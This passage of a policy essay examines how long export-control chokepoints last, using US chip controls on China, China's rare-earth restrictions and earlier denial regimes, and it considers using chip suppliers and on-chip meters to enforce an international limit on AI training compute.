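A moving frontier keeps the chokepoint useful for longer and makes the speed of the domestic programme matter much more than leakage. If need grew by 12 units a year, a target adding 8 units a year would never reach the threshold, while one adding 10 eventually would. Smugglers' one advantage over domestic producers is that they can carry the newest product, as they did with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If leakage stayed at 15 per cent of need as need grew, the 45 years in the table would fall to 18.

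The results depend on how much illegitimacy adds to leakage and yearly growth, which nobody has measured. The starting figures already include the smuggling and investment that scarcity would cause under a rule everyone accepted. If illegitimacy added only 2 points of leakage and half a point of yearly growth, the chokepoint would last 5.1 years instead of 5.6. The choice of threshold matters more, since the chokepoint would last 3.1 years with a threshold of 50 per cent and 8.1 years with one of 90 per cent.

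### Why using a chokepoint wears it out

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global trade and finance run through networks with a few central hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Its power lasts as long as the others would lose more by leaving the network than by staying. Each time the state uses the hub against someone, the target and governments that fear being next have more reason to insulate themselves or build another network.

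Farrell and Newman's example of a chokepoint losing its usefulness in the chip industry is China's reaction to the 2018 ban on sales to ZTE. They do not predict how fast this happens, but they expect it to depend partly on how independent a government is of businesses that want to keep their foreign suppliers. Beijing has shown some of that independence by holding back Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had ordered.

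This argument holds even if nobody feels wronged. A government could think the ban on ZTE entirely justified and still notice that its own companies were vulnerable. A rule that looks arbitrary might make that government more fearful, because it suggests that the next one could target anybody.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses a model to show when a country that dominates a service such as international payments would gain by limiting its coercion. Other governments first decide how much to tax the foreign service or subsidise a domestic one. The dominant country then demands a payment or concession from each foreign firm in return for continued access. A firm accepts if it would be at least as well off as with the domestic alternative.

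Suppose a firm earns 100 with the foreign service and 60 without it. The dominant country can demand 40, which leaves the firm no better off than if it had not used the service. Anticipating this, the firm's government does better to ban the foreign service, because the domestic one improves as more local firms use it and might then let the firm earn 70. In the simplest version of the model, every government reasons this way and the dominant country loses all its power. If the dominant country could commit to taking only a tenth of the firm's earnings, the firm would keep 90, its government would allow the foreign service, and the dominant country would collect 10 instead of nothing.

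The promise works even if it restrains only the country that makes it, but others have to believe it. Washington's reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip make a similar promise about AI chips hard to believe. The model also concerns customers the dominant country wants to keep. It fits Malaysia or India better than China, to which the United States does not want to sell its best chips at any price.

No one in the model cares about fairness. Governments respond only to what the dominant country will be able to take from them. A widely accepted rule could help by making that country's restraint more believable, but so could a contract that both sides privately disliked.

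Clayton and colleagues also find that a supplier's power falls quickly once the target has even a small alternative. With the kind of production function they use and an illustrative elasticity of substitution of 2, losing a supplier with 95 per cent of the market multiplies the input's effective price by 20, while losing one with 85 per cent multiplies it by 6.7. A supplier that wants concessions may therefore lose much of its leverage long before substitutes meet 70 per cent of the need, but one that only wants its rival to have fewer chips can benefit for as long as the shortage lasts.

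### Does legitimacy work only through cooperation?

Goswami explains the success of denial by two things, how much of the supply chain the imposing countries control and how closely they cooperate.

| | Close cooperation | Weak cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong control of supply | Nuclear technology: most effective | Supercomputers for India: moderately effective |
| Weak control of supply | Biotechnology: limited effect | Encryption in the 1990s: least effective |

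A second grid sorts targets by their research ability and their access to other partners. Goswami uses both grids to advise supplier states to attempt complete denial only when they jointly control enough of world production, for example 70 per cent. If the target has strong research, Goswami advises them to limit denial of an emerging technology to five to seven years. These figures are placeholders that Goswami says governments should replace with empirical ones.

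This scheme has no separate axis for legitimacy, but legitimacy can affect cooperation, because Goswami expects an unjust regime to lose international support. Goswami also writes that cooperation "may not matter a lot" when one country controls nearly the whole supply chain. If so, perceived injustice should do little harm to a near-monopoly but more to the chip controls, for which the United States needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

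Most of the evidence from earlier cases agrees with this. The sanctions on Libya weakened when governments stopped cooperating, whereas the opinions of chip vendors in Shenzhen seem to make almost no difference to smuggling. Resentment could also affect the target directly, without involving other governments, by helping a slow domestic programme survive, as it may have done for India's rocket engine.

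Governments can also cooperate with controls that lack legitimacy. Malaysia introduced its chip permits under the threat of tariffs, and the Dutch government adopted restrictions partly to stop Washington from imposing its own. Still, cooperation secured this way needs constant attention from the country applying the pressure.

Companies from CoCom's own member countries broke its embargo on the Soviet bloc. In an essay for the Takshashila Institution, Goswami writes that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold Moscow nine precision milling machines in 1982 for about $17 million. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers. France sold ten similar machines and suffered little for it, which gave other members less reason to hold back. The unequal punishment probably weakened respect for the rules, although the companies that broke them were also making money.

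### How earlier chokepoints compare

| Denied technology | How people judged the denial | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic goods for the Soviet bloc | Members accepted the aim but argued over cases; non-aligned states condemned it | 45 years, with leaks, until the Cold War ended |
| Nuclear trade with India | Most suppliers supported it; India called it discriminatory | 34 years, until suppliers made an exception |
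| Supercomputers for India | India resented it | About 4 years |
| Cryogenic engines for India | India suspected a commercial pretext | About 20 years |
| Arms for South Africa | The UN Security Council backed it unanimously | About 6 years for artillery; for modern fighters, until the embargo ended in 1994 |

How long these chokepoints stayed useful depended more on how difficult the technology was and whether another supplier was available than on whether people considered the denial legitimate. For example, after the United States embargoed China in 1950, the Soviet Union supplied China with 156 major industrial projects, according to the Takshashila Institution essay.

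Several of the chokepoints ended for political reasons, so no one knows how long they would otherwise have lasted. The cases are also too few and too different to show an effect of a year or two, which is the size to expect from the model when need is constant.

### China's rare-earth restrictions

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Manufacturers put some of them in the powerful magnets used in electric motors, wind turbines and weapons. Small amounts of the "heavy" ones, such as dysprosium, keep those magnets working at high temperatures. The ores are fairly common, but separating the metals is hard, and China came to dominate that step.

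In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (Adnkronos, 2026) says China then suspended rare-earth exports to Japan. Beijing denied ordering a halt. China was also limiting rare-earth exports to all countries through quotas and duties.

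The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged those limits at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. China said the limits conserved a scarce resource and protected the environment. A WTO panel rejected both defences in March 2014, and the Appellate Body upheld its findings on every significant claim that August, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*. China had until 2 May 2015 to comply, and removed the quotas and duties that year.

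Few denial regimes have received as clear a judgment against them as China's rare-earth restrictions, yet the chokepoint was still strong in 2025, which is evidence against the idea that illegitimacy wears out chokepoints. China's share of the most common type of rare-earth magnet rose from about 50 per cent in 2005 to 94 per cent in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In 2024 China also refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths.

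In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Exports fell, and some carmakers cut or paused production, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security*. In October, China extended the controls to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites an IEA estimate that full enforcement would put about $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk.

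The two governments reached a truce within weeks. China paused the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its rule extending its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. The deal also covered tariffs, so how much the rare earth threat alone achieved is unclear, but it clearly helped China win a concession on US export controls. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported that in November 2026 China extended its pause until 10 January 2027. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States remains suspended until 27 January, although exporters still need licences, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

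Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, expects the April 2025 licensing system to stay whatever happens in the trade talks, and says the main problem for British companies in 2025 was delay rather than a complete cut-off.

China's compliance with the WTO ruling may have helped preserve its chokepoint. Once the quotas and duties ended, foreign manufacturers could buy Chinese material freely again and had little reason to pay more elsewhere. Molycorp, the only American rare-earth miner, went bankrupt in June 2015, but the end of the duties was at most one cause, because the company had borrowed heavily and prices had been falling since 2011. Still, the ruling removed a grievance and a shortage together, and the outcome is what one would expect if the shortage drove most of the search for substitutes.

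### Japan's search for other suppliers

Japan, the United States and the European Union had the same legal complaint and had won the same case, but Japan did far more about it. Terazawa, an official in its trade ministry, put together a package worth a little over $1 billion to reduce the country's vulnerability, according to a *New York Times* article in *Khaleej Times*. Terazawa recalled critics saying the request was much too large. In 2011, a government agency and the trading house Sojitz invested in Lynas, a struggling Australian mining company. Japan also built up stockpiles.

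The most obvious difference between Japan and its partners is that Japan had already experienced a cut-off. It also had a large magnet industry to protect. These facts explain its behaviour better than its opinion of Chinese export law does, because its partners shared that opinion.

By most accounts, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports has fallen from 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. Caixin Global (2026) gives 58 per cent. But Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions* put it at 80 per cent in January 2026, perhaps because its figure covers different products or a different year. If the lower figures are right, Japan cut China's share by about two percentage points a year over 15 years. At that rate, it would need another 15 years to get 70 per cent of its supply from outside China.

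The average also hides the most difficult part, heavy rare earths. Japan received its first heavy rare earths from Lynas only in October 2025, according to Reuters' *Japan’s Sojitz begins importing heavy rare earths from Australia* (2025). Lynas has since agreed to reserve 75 per cent of its heavy rare-earth output for Japan, in a deal that also sets a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for other rare earths. A minimum price protects a new supplier if Chinese exporters cut their prices. Japanese companies still faced disruption when China tightened its controls on Japan in January 2026, so it is hard to agree with Goswami that Japan greatly reduced its dependence in just five years.

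Manufacturers also responded by improving their own technology. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that the industries most exposed to China's 2010 restrictions increased their rare-earth innovation and exports more than other industries did. In the researchers' calibrated model, this innovation offset the economic losses the restrictions caused. Their summary for RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, adds that Chinese industries did not benefit from their access to cheap rare earths. The innovation did not create a second refining industry, and because the study compared industries by their exposure to shortage, it cannot show whether indignation played any part.

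Governments have moved faster since 2025. According to an IEA report described by the trade publication Enlit, public funding committed to critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion, and the largest supplier's share of rare-earth refining fell from more than 90 per cent to 85 per cent. In June 2026 the G7 countries agreed that no country outside the group should supply more than 60 per cent of rare earths and magnets by 2030.

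Gracelin Baskaran, an analyst at CSIS, argues in *China's rare earth clampdown backfired* that China still has leverage but it "will only go down". She may be right, and a drop in share from above 90 per cent to 85 can matter a lot if power falls as steeply as Clayton and colleagues calculate. But China still separates about 90 per cent of heavy rare earths. The IEA expects that planned projects worldwide to diversify supply beyond the main suppliers' existing plants will be able to refine only about two-thirds of their expected mine output by 2035 and turn one-third into magnets.

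This burst of investment came after production lines stopped, whereas the WTO ruling had prompted little investment. Resentment may also have contributed, since many governments condemned the 2025 controls as unfair. But resentment alone was not enough to drive such investment in the decade after 2014, when Chinese supplies were cheap and available.

### When China could replace foreign chip technology

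A large market share does not by itself make a chokepoint durable. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other factors, including switching costs, existing stocks, and the time needed to test and approve a new product or build a factory. These factors differ for lithography, memory and AI chips, as do estimates of when China could do without foreign suppliers.

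| Technology | China's position in late 2026 | Estimated date of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | A model of a simpler machine on display | Overdue since the official target of 2025 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | A laboratory prototype | Official goal of working chips by 2028; 2030 according to people close to the project |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT preparing to make HBM3 | About four years behind the leaders; no firm date for catching up |
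| AI chips | Growing output but severe shortages | 70 per cent self-sufficiency by about 2030, according to Morgan Stanley |

Lithography looks like the most durable chokepoint. The dates Reuters reported in December 2025 for China's extreme-ultraviolet machine are for the first working chips, not mass production. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and commercial chips followed almost two decades later. Chinese engineers should be quicker because they can learn from ASML's experience, but they would still have to produce reliable machines in quantity and train chipmakers to use them.

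China is closer to replacing foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The South Korean company SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022, so the Chinese company CXMT would be about four years behind if it started now. HBM3 may be good enough for many Chinese accelerators. But the leading companies have moved on to HBM4, and CXMT would remain four years behind if it improved only as fast as they do.

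In November 2026 Chinese buyers were paying up to six times the American price for some Nvidia servers, which suggests that the American chokepoint on finished AI chips still worked. Morgan Stanley put Chinese self-sufficiency at 42 per cent in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power. Their sum, about 75 per cent, exceeds the model's threshold of 70, but this does not show that the chokepoint has failed, because the two figures measure different things and neither is a share of what Chinese companies need.

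Goswami expects China to reach parity in semiconductors "in a decade", or about 2036, but gives no calculation for that date. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* gives no date but calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative", because they work only while the United States and its allies have technology that China needs. The paper also argues that Chinese products need only be nearly as good as foreign ones. This is truer for running AI models than for training the most advanced ones, because Nvidia's newer chips keep raising the standard for training.

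A decline in the controls' legitimacy would probably matter most for lithography. If the Dutch government stopped cooperating, ASML could service more machines in China, and Chinese chipmakers would gain immediately. For AI chips, factory capacity and memory limit domestic growth in 2026, and anger at the controls cannot quickly increase either.

### Using the same suppliers to enforce a compute agreement

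Some researchers want governments to use these suppliers for a different purpose, to enforce an international limit on the computing power anyone can use to train AI. Chips suit this purpose because large clusters of them are easy to detect and few companies can make the parts. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development. They favour using it for an internationally coordinated halt, which might have to last decades while scientists learn how to proceed safely.

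*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical ways of monitoring or limiting chips and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed, such as a meter built into the chip that counts its calculations. It cites an estimate that such devices need 18 months to four years of development, and then four more years before enough chips contain them. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would contain them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

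That is five and a half to eight years away. A chokepoint with 5.6 years left would barely outlast the fastest schedule, and one with 3.5 years left would end about two years too soon. Even the small effects of illegitimacy in the model could therefore determine whether an agreement came in time. By the early 2030s China may also be making most of its own AI chips, which would contain a meter only if China agreed to install one.

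A halt could shorten the chokepoint's life, because the country that is behind no longer has to keep up with an advancing frontier once governments stop it. In the model, a target takes ten years to escape the chokepoint if its need grows by 5 units a year, but only 5.6 years if its need stays constant. Gas centrifuges became easier to replace for much the same reason. Better algorithms would also help a rule-breaker by reducing the number of chips needed for a given result.

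An agreement that bound the United States and China equally would remove some of China's reasons to build substitutes. China could no longer complain that the rule singled it out. If the agreement let China buy chips for permitted uses, the shortage would ease and Nvidia would win back customers from Huawei. When China ended its rare-earth quotas, most foreign buyers similarly went back to buying from China.

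Even under an agreement that limited both countries equally, China would have other reasons to make its own chips. It wanted its own chip industry long before the current controls, and Huawei's managers and investors would want to keep the business they have gained. China would also have to consider what would happen if the agreement collapsed. The suppliers would still be in the United States and allied countries, so China would be far easier to cut off than the United States. Chinese officials have already asked Nvidia about back doors in the H20, and they would be unlikely to welcome a chip with an officially approved back door.

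Clayton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. When the dominant country commits to restraint, other governments stop banning its service but still tax it to limit their dependence. A reciprocal rule would therefore probably slow substitution without ending it. China might slow its substitution further if it held a large stock of chips on its own soil, or if suppliers could refuse a sale only with the approval of a body in which China had a vote. But those guarantees would also make it easier for China to break the agreement and keep going for a while.

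Governments that accept this trade-off would need to plan for Chinese factories to become suppliers under the agreement. Ansari suggests a standard like the one for nuclear inspections, which requires tampering to leave visible evidence but does not require cheating to be impossible. Inspectors could apply that standard to Chinese chips as well as American ones, but they would need China's permission to enter the factories.
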